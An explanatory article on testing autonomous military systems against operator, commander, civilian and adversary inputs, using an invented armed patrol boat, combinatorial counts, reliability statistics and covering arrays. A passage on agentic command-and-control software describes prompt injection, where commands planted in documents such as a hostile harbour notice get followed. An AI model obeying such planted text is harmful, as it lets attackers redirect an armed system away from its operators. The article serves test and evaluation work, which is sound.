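# Testing autonomous military systems against the range of human inputs before operational use

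## Human inputs to autonomous military systems and what testing before use is for

An autonomous military system is a machine or piece of software that carries out a task people give it without anyone steering it from moment to moment. Examples include drones that navigate on their own, missile defences that fire at incoming rockets, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, and increasingly the software that assigns such machines to targets. People continue to affect these systems after handing over the task. Operators send commands, commanders change the task, friendly soldiers and civilians move through the area its sensors cover, and enemies try to mislead it. Testers try to find out how the system responds to these inputs before anyone's life depends on it. Engineers then fix what they can, and whoever has to approve the system learns roughly how much risk remains.

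A human input here is anything a person does, or fails to do, that changes what the system senses, what instructions reach it or what it decides. The definition is deliberately broad and includes a fisherman crossing the bow of an uncrewed boat or an operator stepping away from the controls.

### Autonomy, and how it differs from AI

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, provides a widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system as any weapon which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can watch an engagement and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

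Which of the two categories a system falls into can depend on how people use it. The directive classes some homing missiles as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a crew launches at the wrong moment, the missile may select a target from whatever is in view.

This vocabulary is not settled. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department, which the memorandum calls the Department of War, 90 days from early June to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, treated the update as still pending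 in July and complained that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous". The 2023 wording may therefore not last, though the article argued that the definitions need tightening, not an overhaul.

Autonomy is also distinct from artificial intelligence, though the two are easily confused. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of doing the task. A weapon could select and engage targets by following fixed rules that a programmer wrote, without any machine learning. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted a Pentagon official who said that not every autonomous weapon system will use AI. Software that sorts satellite photographs for an analyst, meanwhile, may use AI heavily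 and have almost no autonomy.

The difference between an AI component and an autonomous system changes what testers measure. They can score a component alone, for instance by how often an image classifier correctly tells a fishing boat from a warship. Test results for an autonomous system mean little unless the test includes a mission and the people involved. Even an excellent classifier score doesn't show what happens when the operator distrusts the classifier and overrides it, or trusts it too much.

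Sources disagree about whether software that directs weapons is itself a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition depends on function, so software that picks targets and assigns drones to them should count as a weapon system just as much as the drone. The department's guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act from its own scope. The directive's wording seems to support Bondar and Mande where software selects and engages targets without a person, though they say this is mostly still to come. Their point already applies to testing, because much of the human input to a weapon passes through such software first. For example, the Ukrainian battlefield management system Delta takes in reports that civilians submit through chatbots, alongside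 feeds from drones and satellites, so a civilian who misreports a vehicle gives a military system false input without being near it.

### Human behaviour in the definition of failure

The directive defines failure too broadly for a test programme to look only for broken parts and bad code. A failure is an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the system's inability to perform as its designers intended. The causes the directive lists include human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor or receiver false signals), decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. By a rough count, seven of these eleven causes start with human action, two involving the system's own users and five involving the enemy.

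Because the definition includes the word "perceived", it also counts as a failure when an operator mistakenly believes that a working system has frozen and restarts it in the middle of an engagement. Inspecting the machine alone would not reveal this kind of failure.

The list does not name civilians or friendly forces. The directive covers them through unanticipated situations and through unintended engagements, which it aims above all to prevent. An unintended engagement is the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The older 2012 wording, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, spoke of force "resulting in damage" to things that "human operators" did not intend as targets. The 2023 text makes two changes that matter to testers. It drops the condition that force must result in damage,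 so a shot fired at the wrong boat now seems to count even if it misses. It also adds commanders' intentions to operators', which creates a difficulty when the two differ.

### Human inputs by source and by kind

It helps to sort inputs first by who produces them. The operator group includes the people who work the controls, load maps or prepare payloads. Commanders set tasks, limits and rules for the use of force. Friendly forces mostly affect a system by being near it, where they move, transmit, shoot and sometimes forget to switch on the beacon that identifies them. Civilians also affect a system by being near it, but they have no training and don't know what behavior it is designed to handle. Adversaries study the system and adapt to it. One mission can involve several of these people at once. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind one strike by a first-person-view drone, including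 a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer and the commander who decides on the strike.

The other way to sort inputs is by how they relate to what the system needs at that moment. In the table, the example of an absent input is based on the CSIS account of drones in Ukraine, and the other examples are hypothetical.

| Kind | What marks it | Military example |
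|---|---|---|
| Correct | The person means it, and it fits the procedure and the moment | An air-defence operator confirms that a track is an incoming missile and authorises fire in time |
| Mistaken | The system can carry it out, but it rests on a slip or a false belief | A drone operator swaps two digits of a grid reference and sends the aircraft over friendly troops |
| Out of order | Each step is right and the sequence is wrong | A crew arms a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, before loading the limits of its search area |
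| Late | It was right when the person decided, and events have overtaken it | An order to cease fire reaches a missile battery after the launch |
| Contradictory | The system cannot obey both of two inputs | A company commander tells a ground robot to hold at a bridge while headquarters tells it to cross |
| Absent | An input that the system needs never comes | Jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, and the drone falls or drifts off course |
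| Deceptive | Someone stages it to bring about the wrong response | Enemy troops set out inflatable tanks with heaters inside for target-recognition software to find |

The list includes correct inputs because a system can mishandle those too, and a tester who tries only unusual inputs will miss these failures. The kinds of input also overlap. In the jamming case, the pilot's input is missing because of an adversary's act, so the event has two sources. Similarly, an order that arrives late often contradicts a newer one.

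Sorting the inputs matters because several kinds can't be identified from the message alone. "Hold fire" can be correct at one moment and late ten seconds after, and whether "arm" is out of order depends on what came before it. A tester who tries each command once in an idle system therefore tests none of the out-of-order, late or contradictory cases, however many commands are tried.

Missing inputs need particular attention in testing because safeguards often depend on a person responding. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must either stop or obtain further input from the operator. The second option works only if the operator answers, so testers have to find out what the weapon does while it waits and how long it waits.

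### An invented patrol boat

The later arithmetic uses one example, an uncrewed patrol boat that guards the approach to a harbour and is armed with a machine gun. The boat and its numbers are invented. One operator supervises it from a console on shore. The boat steers itself, avoids other traffic, and detects and follows craft that come too close.

The console has 12 settings, each with 4 possible values. The settings are weapon mode, patrol area, top speed, minimum distance from other craft, use of radar, use of cameras, alarm sensitivity, what counts as a threatening approach, how to warn, what to do if the radio link drops, how often to report, and who may take over control. For example, the operator can set the craft to stop, return to harbour, finish the current leg, or carry on with the patrol if the link drops.

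The boat's weapon has four modes: locked, warn only, fire at a craft the operator has selected, and defend the boat under supervision. The directive classes the boat as a semi-autonomous weapon in the third mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the fourth, so a single menu choice can change its category.

Besides the settings, the operator can send any of 40 commands at any time, such as "hold position", "follow this contact", "resume patrol" and "cease fire". The operator can also type a task in plain language, such as "keep an eye on the trawlers north of the breakwater but stay clear of their nets". Software on the boat turns the sentence into settings and commands. Testers can list all 40 commands and every value of every setting, but they can't list every sentence an operator might type.

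### The stages of testing and what each should establish

Testing before use means testing before fielding, which is when a military makes a system available for operations rather than for exercises or experiments. Testing usually progresses from individual parts to the whole system, and from artificial conditions to realistic ones.

Component tests come first, often at the contractor's site. They should establish that each part works, for example that the console sends "hold position" when the operator presses that button, or that the classifier recognises a dinghy in stored photographs. People are represented in these tests only by recorded data or a signal on a wire.

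In simulation, testers run the boat's software in an artificial harbour, where they can repeat a near-collision a thousand times at little cost and without hurting anyone. Simulation should show how the parts behave together over many conditions, including those too dangerous to stage. The human inputs may come from scripts, human models (software that stands in for a person) or real operators. In human-in-the-loop simulation, real operators work at a real console while the sea and the traffic are artificial. Results apply to the actual boat only as far as the simulation resembles it. For that reason, the Department of Defense wants its officials to accredit each simulation for a specific intended use, as its guidebook explains. A simulation good enough for testing collision avoidance may be useless for studying how operators react to alarms.

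Developmental testing continues throughout design and construction, overlaps with simulation, and eventually includes trials of the real boat on the water. It aims to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply and to check the boat against its specification. The specification itself often causes problems. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, testers can't check "The boat shall respond safely to operator commands" until somebody specifies which commands, in which situations, and what a safe response looks like. They need what software engineers call a test oracle, a rule or a person to decide whether the response in a given test was right. Even experienced officers may disagree about the right response to the seventh kind of input, or to two contradictory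 orders.

Operational testing checks whether the boat is fit for its mission when its intended users operate it. The testers should be able to put representative operators at the console, meaning people whose training, experience and workload match those of the eventual users, and to have others play the adversary under realistic conditions. A sailor at the end of a night watch may send "resume patrol" twice. Developmental testing could easily have missed this input, because an engineer who has worked with the boat for two years knows not to send it.

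Current practice is less orderly than this sequence. The guidebook urges programmes to replace the separate stages with a continuum, where stages overlap and testing continues after the military has accepted the system. This is partly for speed and partly because software keeps changing.

The guidebook also says that testing before use matters more for these systems than for older ones because, when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester. On a crewed boat, a helmsman who hears a garbled order asks the bridge to repeat it, but an uncrewed boat is programmed to request a repeat only if its designers thought of that. Testers should notice if they did not.

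### Operating envelope, coverage and residual risk

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the system is expected to work. It covers human behaviour as well as the waves, visibility and range that engineers readily think of. For the patrol boat, it might include waves of up to two metres, up to thirty craft in view, a trained operator who answers an alert within twenty seconds, and civilian crews who follow the collision rules. A fisherman who ignored those rules would then unknowingly take the patrol boat outside its envelope.

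Official language supports different answers on how far beyond that edge tests should go. One of the department's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, calls for testing AI capabilities within their defined uses. The White House memorandum similarly defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, but it defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance "including outside intended operating conditions". Tests that stop at the edge of the envelope can support a claim of reliability but provide little evidence of robustness. The wider standard seems right for a weapon because an adversary has good reason to push the system outside its envelope, though unlike the narrower standard, it is open-ended.

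Coverage is the share of relevant input conditions and combinations that the tests have exercised. It differs from code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines or branches that ran during testing. Testers could run every line of the boat's software without ever sending "hold position" while the link was dropping.

A coverage figure is only meaningful if testers state what it counts. Suppose they make four runs with the patrol boat, the first with all 12 settings at their first value, the second with all at their second, and so on. They have tried all 48 single values, so coverage of single values is 100%. But any two settings have 16 combinations of values, and there are 66 pairs of settings, which makes 1,056 pairs of values. Each run covers 66 of these, so the four runs cover 264, or 25%. They cover only four of the millions of complete combinations of all 12 settings. None of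 these figures includes commands, or their order and timing. Harmless and deadly combinations also count equally towards coverage, so a high percentage may still leave out the most important case.

Residual risk is what remains after design changes, testing and safeguards, and someone has to accept it before the system goes into use. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never engaging anything. The definition puts no number on "acceptable". The directive also requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 edition makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. Testers can measure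 how long an operator took to approve a shot and how often she was wrong, but they cannot determine from those data whether she exercised enough judgment.

Suppose the patrol boat's testers discover that it ignores "hold position" when the command arrives within a second of "resume patrol". Engineers correct the fault, and the testers repeat the run. The navy adds a drill in which operators check that the boat has stopped. Another pair of commands that nobody tested may well have the same defect, and the officer who approves the boat accepts that risk.

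## Why no test programme can cover every human input

The console of the invented patrol boat has 12 settings with 4 values each, so an operator can set the boat up in 4^12, or 16,777,216, different ways. A simulator that finished one run every second, day and night, would need about 194 days to try each once. Five commands in a row, each chosen from 40, make 40^5, or 102,400,000, possible sequences, which would take the same simulator about three years and three months.

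A thousand simulators running in parallel could test the settings and the sequences separately, taking under five hours for the settings and a little over a day for the sequences. But a sequence that is harmless under one setup may be dangerous under another, so a complete test would have to try every sequence under every setup. That makes about 1.7 quadrillion cases, which would take one simulator 54 million years and a thousand simulators 54,000 years. If testers also distinguished just short, medium and long pauses between commands, each five-command sequence would become 81 sequences, because it contains four pauses.

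Somebody also has to judge whether each response was right. An officer who judged one run a minute for eight hours a day would need about 96 years to get through the settings alone. Testing on this scale therefore needs a test oracle that a computer can apply.

When operators type tasks, the number of possible inputs is no longer finite, because an operator can always add another clause to a sentence. A length limit on the text box would make the number finite, but still too large to test. A vocabulary of 500 words gives about 2.4 × 10^32 strings of twelve words. If only one in a trillion made sense, about 240 quintillion sentences would remain.

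### Why the count keeps growing

The Department of Defense guidebook puts the possible conditions and scenarios "in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". The factors it lists include weather and terrain, but many involve people: pedestrians, bystanders, intruders, friendly forces with no part in the mission, teammates in any number, and whatever the adversary might do. The guidebook doesn't derive the figure, and there is no exact one because the total depends on how finely testers divide each factor. The patrol boat's console alone allows more than a trillion combinations, without counting fog or trawlers.

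Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) describe the problem as a "state-space explosion" in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the Pentagon. A state includes the current input, the contents of the system's memory, the mission, and the available courses of action, which an advanced system may construct for itself instead of picking from a list. The same "hold position" command may therefore need one test after a quiet night and another after three false alarms.

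They argue that the space grows even faster when people and machines share the work of perceiving, reasoning and choosing. The team's performance then depends on timing and psychology, which they say add orders of magnitude to the complexity. They make an exception for simple automatic functions such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold and which ordinary testing handles well.

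Sparrow and colleagues also conclude that testers can never try even a representative sample of the combinations. The number of combinations can't fully explain this, because a good sample needn't grow with the population. Their better reason is that nobody knows the distribution to sample from, "even in the absence of an adversary".

### What a run of successes can show

Suppose testers draw runs at random from the conditions that the boat will meet in service. Every run has the same chance p of failure, and no run affects another. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough runs that a boat failing at rate p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

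(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the boat needs 29,956 runs without a failure. A simulator doing one run a second would finish these in a little over eight hours, but live trials at ten runs a day would take more than eight years.

This formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so 30,000 runs are enough whether the boat has a thousand possible inputs or a quadrillion. The counts above therefore don't by themselves make testing futile. But the result is only an average over the kinds of run that testers drew. If the boat mishandles exactly one of the 102,400,000 command sequences, 30,000 sequences drawn at random have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of including it.

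If one of 30,000 runs fails, testers can claim only a failure rate below about 1.6 in 10,000 at the same confidence. They would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even that isn't a very demanding target. A fleet of twenty boats, each meeting fifty other craft a day, would have a thousand encounters daily. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, one encounter would go wrong every ten days on average.

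### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 consider much lower target failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, the kind of requirement that applies to aircraft controls. This implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. One copy under test would run for about 1.1 million years before its first expected failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would still need 114 years.

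Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by recording how the failure rate fell as they removed bugs and projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six recorded bug removals. Even if the trend held perfectly, the program would reach the required level only after 23 removals, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

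Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote does not shorten the testing. If each version failed once in a million inputs and the failures were independent, two versions would hardly ever fail together. But programmers find the same problems hard, so their versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

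Testing takes far less time if a system receives very few inputs and testers can try each one in a fraction of a second. By their table, testing to the aircraft standard would take about 16 months at one input a day and a tenth of a second per test. A boat doesn't meet these conditions even if its operator sends only a handful of commands each watch, because its software keeps taking in sensor readings between commands, and a tester who wants to know whether "hold position" worked has to simulate the minutes that follow.

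Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same limit using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. They calculated that if a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer who started with no opinion should believe it has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further time t. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify belief in a 50% chance of surviving another thousand, and the same confidence in a billion hours of operation requires a billion hours of testing without failure.

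An observer may start with a better opinion of the system, perhaps because its design is simple or its predecessors did well. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, after only a thousand hours of testing, must in effect believe in the million hours before testing starts.

In tests of a command and control system, the kind of software through which commanders direct forces, total testing time after the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Debugging finds the frequent faults early, and the ones that remain turn up more and more slowly. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A bad repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can rule that out.

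The papers proved that testers can't confirm extremely low failure rates in any practical time if they watch only for failures and begin without strong evidence of another kind. The further claim, that no other evidence could make up for this limit, was an argument about the methods of 1993, but it has had lasting influence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Militaries do field some systems on other evidence. Sparrow and colleagues point to equipment containing explosives, which they say enters service once analysis has put the chance of a catastrophe below a threshold of one in a million or less, although no test could confirm such a figure.

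How much this matters for a weapon depends on how serious the failure is. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy also makes faults more likely. A navy might accept a boat that takes a wrong turn once in 10,000 encounters, and 30,000 test runs without a wrong turn can support a claim to that rate. It would presumably want a far lower rate for firing on a fishing boat.

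### The same arithmetic on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

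That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate near the human rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take those hundred cars some 400 years. Testers would expect about 96 deaths over that distance. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. More common events require far less driving. Reported injuries ran at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough.

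Cars are in some ways easier to test than the patrol boat. Officials count road deaths, so Kalra and Paddock had a human failure rate to compare with, and developers can test cars in the same traffic they will later drive in. The patrol boat's testers would first have to find out how often crewed boats challenge the wrong craft, and they can't test the boat in a real attack.

### Why people break the assumptions

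The zero-failure formula is mathematically sound, but it holds only if testers draw runs from the conditions of actual use, the runs are independent and the chance of failure stays constant. People violate all three conditions, and adversaries pose a more serious problem.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that reliability varies considerably between users. At the time they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If the patrol boat mishandles one "cease fire" in a hundred, and testers send the command in one run out of a thousand, the boat fails once in 100,000 runs and will probably pass. A crew in a crowded harbour who need the command in one encounter out of twenty would see a failure every 2,000 encounters, five times the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

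Runs by the same person are not independent, because they resemble each other. Suppose 30 operators make 1,000 runs each without a failure. If failure depends entirely on habit, such as pressing "resume patrol" twice when tired, the testers have in effect sampled only 30 people. If none of them has the habit, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one operator in ten has it. Usually, failure depends only partly on who the operator is. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per person and ρ measures how alike one person's runs are, from 0 to 1. Even with ρ at 0.05, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to roughly 590 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. More runs by the same 30 people would hardly lower that limit, so the testers need more people.

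The assumption of a constant chance of failure also fails, because operators change once they know the system. Butler and Finelli state this assumption and add that the task is even harder without it, since testers would have to estimate a different failure rate for each moment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) summarises human-factors research showing that as a system becomes more reliable in routine work, its operators give it less attention and are less ready to step in when something goes wrong.

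Suppose an autonomous boat picks out the wrong craft once in a thousand encounters. In trials, its operator catches nine of every ten such errors, so she misses one error in every 10,000 encounters. Six months later, after seeing hundreds of correct choices, she catches only six in ten. She now misses four errors in every 10,000 encounters, although the software hasn't changed. Errors can also become less frequent as operators learn which commands confuse the boat and stop using them. In both cases, the trial results no longer reflect how the boat and its operator perform together.

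Failure rates measured in random tests don't hold against adversaries, because adversaries don't choose inputs at random. If an autonomous boat fails only when a dinghy approaches at one particular angle behind a trawler, the failure might occur by chance once in ten million encounters. An enemy who has found that angle can use it every time. Limited knowledge and time may keep the enemy from ever finding it, but the number of random runs the boat has survived doesn't measure how hard the weakness is to discover. One discovery may also work against the whole fleet because, as Sparrow and colleagues point out, machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment.

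### Software that chooses its own inputs

The boat's testers could decide what to send it, but testers can only partly control the inputs to the systems that Richard and colleagues examine. These are agentic AI systems for command and control, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps, picks its own tools and sources, and keeps a memory between sessions. The paper does not cover simple rule-based systems, older forms of machine learning or chatbots without memory. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced one such agentic capability, Agent Network, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

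The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and identified eight in total.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | What strains it in an agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can specify the relevant behaviour and divide it into classes | The system devises new actions as it works |
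| Specifiable inputs | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | The system decides which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | They know before deployment which platforms, services and tools the system will use | New tools and agents join after certification |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early variation changes every later step |
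| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when they designed the test | The system reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another agent's input |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene | Many fast, opaque decisions leave little time for checking |

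The most important assumption here is that testers can specify the inputs in advance. Specifying them lets testers choose what to send, trace a response back to the condition that produced it, argue that the test resembles operations, and check that each incoming message has the right format and a permitted value. All four are harder when an agent searches for information during the run, because part of its input doesn't exist until it searches.

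An upgraded patrol boat might respond to the sentence about trawlers and nets by looking up fishing licences, reading the harbour master's notices and requesting a neighbouring ship's radar picture. If testers type the same sentence twice but a new notice is posted between the runs, the boat receives two different inputs. The people supplying its inputs now include a licensing clerk and the harbour master, neither of whom has ever seen the console.

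Text from such sources can also act as an order, because language models don't reliably separate the material they read from the instructions they should follow. Richard and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted commands in documents and the models followed them. A hostile notice might pass every check on format and range.

Tracing cause and effect also becomes harder. Testers might run the boat in clear weather and in fog to see how fog affects its decisions. If the software consults the neighbour's radar only in fog, the weather and the source of information change together, and either could cause a worse decision. According to the paper, testers can still limit the scenario and the available tools, repeat each trial many times, and probe the system with hostile content. But they can't control exactly what the agent reads.

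Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred the strain on testing methods from the properties of agents and descriptions of the methods. They ran no experiments, so they did not measure how well an established military test programme predicts an agent's performance in the field. Other researchers have demonstrated some of the underlying problems, such as planted instructions and varying output from identical prompts, but most of the relevant literature was written before agents were deployed. The study also relied on public documents, so it may have missed solutions in classified programmes. Its eight assumptions are best read as a list of places where a test result might mislead.

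### Classes instead of lists

Richard and colleagues themselves give a good reply to this counting argument. Established testing has only ever required a space that testers can partition, describe by parameters or otherwise bound, so that a sample can represent every behaviour. Whether the patrol boat reports every five minutes or every ten probably makes no difference to how it avoids a ferry. If testers can show that, they may treat the two as one case, and many such mergers could reduce 16,777,216 setups to a few hundred. Covering arrays, compact sets of tests that include every combination of values for any few settings, reduce the number of runs further.

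The reply works only if the members of a class behave alike, which is less certain for software than for most engineered products. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that software has no such continuity, because its failures are caused by specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than by a single load that testers could increase step by step.

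Human inputs are also hard to test because two of them can look alike but mean very different things. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined system that proposes where to send military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one.

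Partitioning is reasonable for the boat's settings and its 40 commands, as long as testers check some of the cases they have merged. It is much weaker for typed tasks and for software that gathers its own information, because nobody has shown which sentences or documents can be grouped together. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the position that no system can be dependable under all conditions, and so asks developers to state exactly what they claim. The navy could claim only that the boat obeys its 40 commands under a stated range of settings, and leave the text box switched off.

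## Choosing a small set of tests to stand for many inputs

### Classes and their edges

In equivalence partitioning, software testers group inputs that a system should treat alike and try only one or two from each group. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) apply this method to a cash machine's withdrawal program in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They divide the amount requested into zero, multiples of 20, other amounts and the largest possible number, and card numbers into valid and invalid. Dividing all 11 inputs this way still leaves 262,144 combinations.

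The distance from the patrol boat to another craft can take any value, but the boat's response should change at only a few of them. If the operator has set the minimum distance to 50 metres, testers might use three classes: farther than 50 metres, closer than 50 metres, and no valid reading. Testers can easily forget the last class because no operator would choose it, but a radar fault or a jammer can produce it.

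Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of classes, such as writing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to". Boundary-value testing therefore adds cases at each edge and just on either side of it, such as 49, 50 and 51 metres for an edge at 50 metres.

The most important edge on the boat is probably one of timing. Suppose the boat is in its supervised mode and fires three-second bursts. A "cease fire" command can reach it before the software sends the firing signal, during the burst, or after the burst. Testers could send one command in the middle of each period. At each of the two edges between periods, they could send one command a tenth of a second early, one exactly on the edge and one a tenth of a second late, for nine runs in all.

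If the "cease fire" command arrives before the firing signal, no round should leave the gun, and if it arrives during the burst, the gun should stop at once. The specification must define what happens when the two signals coincide. If the command arrives after the burst, the software must still remember it and block the next burst, even though the gun is already silent. A programmer could easily have written code that discards the command whenever the gun isn't firing.

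These are the times when the command reaches the boat. If the radio link delays the command by 0.4 seconds, an operator who presses the button 0.3 seconds before the firing signal is too late. Testers need the arrival time to check the software, and the time of the button press to work out how late an operator can safely decide.

### Covering combinations with few runs

Some failures occur only when two or more conditions coincide, so testing each class separately will miss them. In combinatorial testing, each run tries many combinations at once. Three settings with two values each allow eight setups, but four runs are enough to include every pair of values:

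| Run | Radar | Cameras | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Siren |
| 2 | On | Off | Lamp |
| 3 | Off | On | Lamp |
| 4 | Off | Off | Siren |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, so this is a small covering array for pairs. It leaves out half of the triples, including radar on, cameras on and warning by lamp, so the tests would miss a fault that needed all three of those settings.

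The boat's 12 settings have 1,056 pairs of values and 14,080 triples (220 groups of three settings, with 64 combinations each). One run covers 66 pairs and 220 triples, so testers need at least 16 runs to cover the pairs and 64 to cover the triples, even if no run repeats anything. With this many settings, some repetition is unavoidable, so the real minimums are higher. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* that the smallest array covering all pairs for seven settings of four values has 21 runs. Twelve settings need at least as many, because deleting five columns from an array for twelve would leave a valid array for seven.

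Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the sizes of the arrays that NIST's free software produces for 10 and 15 settings of four values each. The size of an array for the boat's 12 settings should fall between those two.

| | All pairs | All triples | All sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lower limit | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| NIST software, 10 settings | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| NIST software, 15 settings | 33 | 179 | 940 |
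| Random runs needed, 10 settings | 145 | 914 | 2,256 |
| Random runs needed, 15 settings | 121 | 672 | 2,568 |

An officer who judged one run a minute could finish the pairs in about half an hour and the triples in three hours. Smaller arrays may exist, since Grömping notes in slides from 2025 that the arrays in NIST's library are sometimes much larger than the best known ones.

Random runs do better than the table may suggest. For 15 settings, 33 random runs cover about 89% of the pairs, and most of the extra runs needed for full coverage are spent on the last few pairs. The number of values per setting affects the size of the array more than the number of settings does. Going from 10 settings to 25 raises the number of runs needed to cover all pairs from 30 to 39, but keeping 10 settings and going from four values to six raises it to 66. Testers who divide their classes too finely will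 therefore need many more runs.

### How many conditions recorded failures needed

Whether testing all pairs or triples of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to trigger a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted these conditions in 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for gathering and storing scientific data. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures. Tests of all pairs would have revealed 93% of the failures, and tests of all triples 98%.

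Earlier studies of other software examined how many conditions had to combine to trigger a failure. Among recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Some famous failures needed only one condition. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the network and disabled the ship. Testers would have had a good chance of finding that fault if they had treated zero as a separate class of input.

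The system in the comparison most like an autonomous weapon was Remote Agent, a program that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Testing all pairs found over 80% of the flaws that made its planning software produce an incorrect plan or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. The researchers did not investigate how many conditions it took to trigger the rest.

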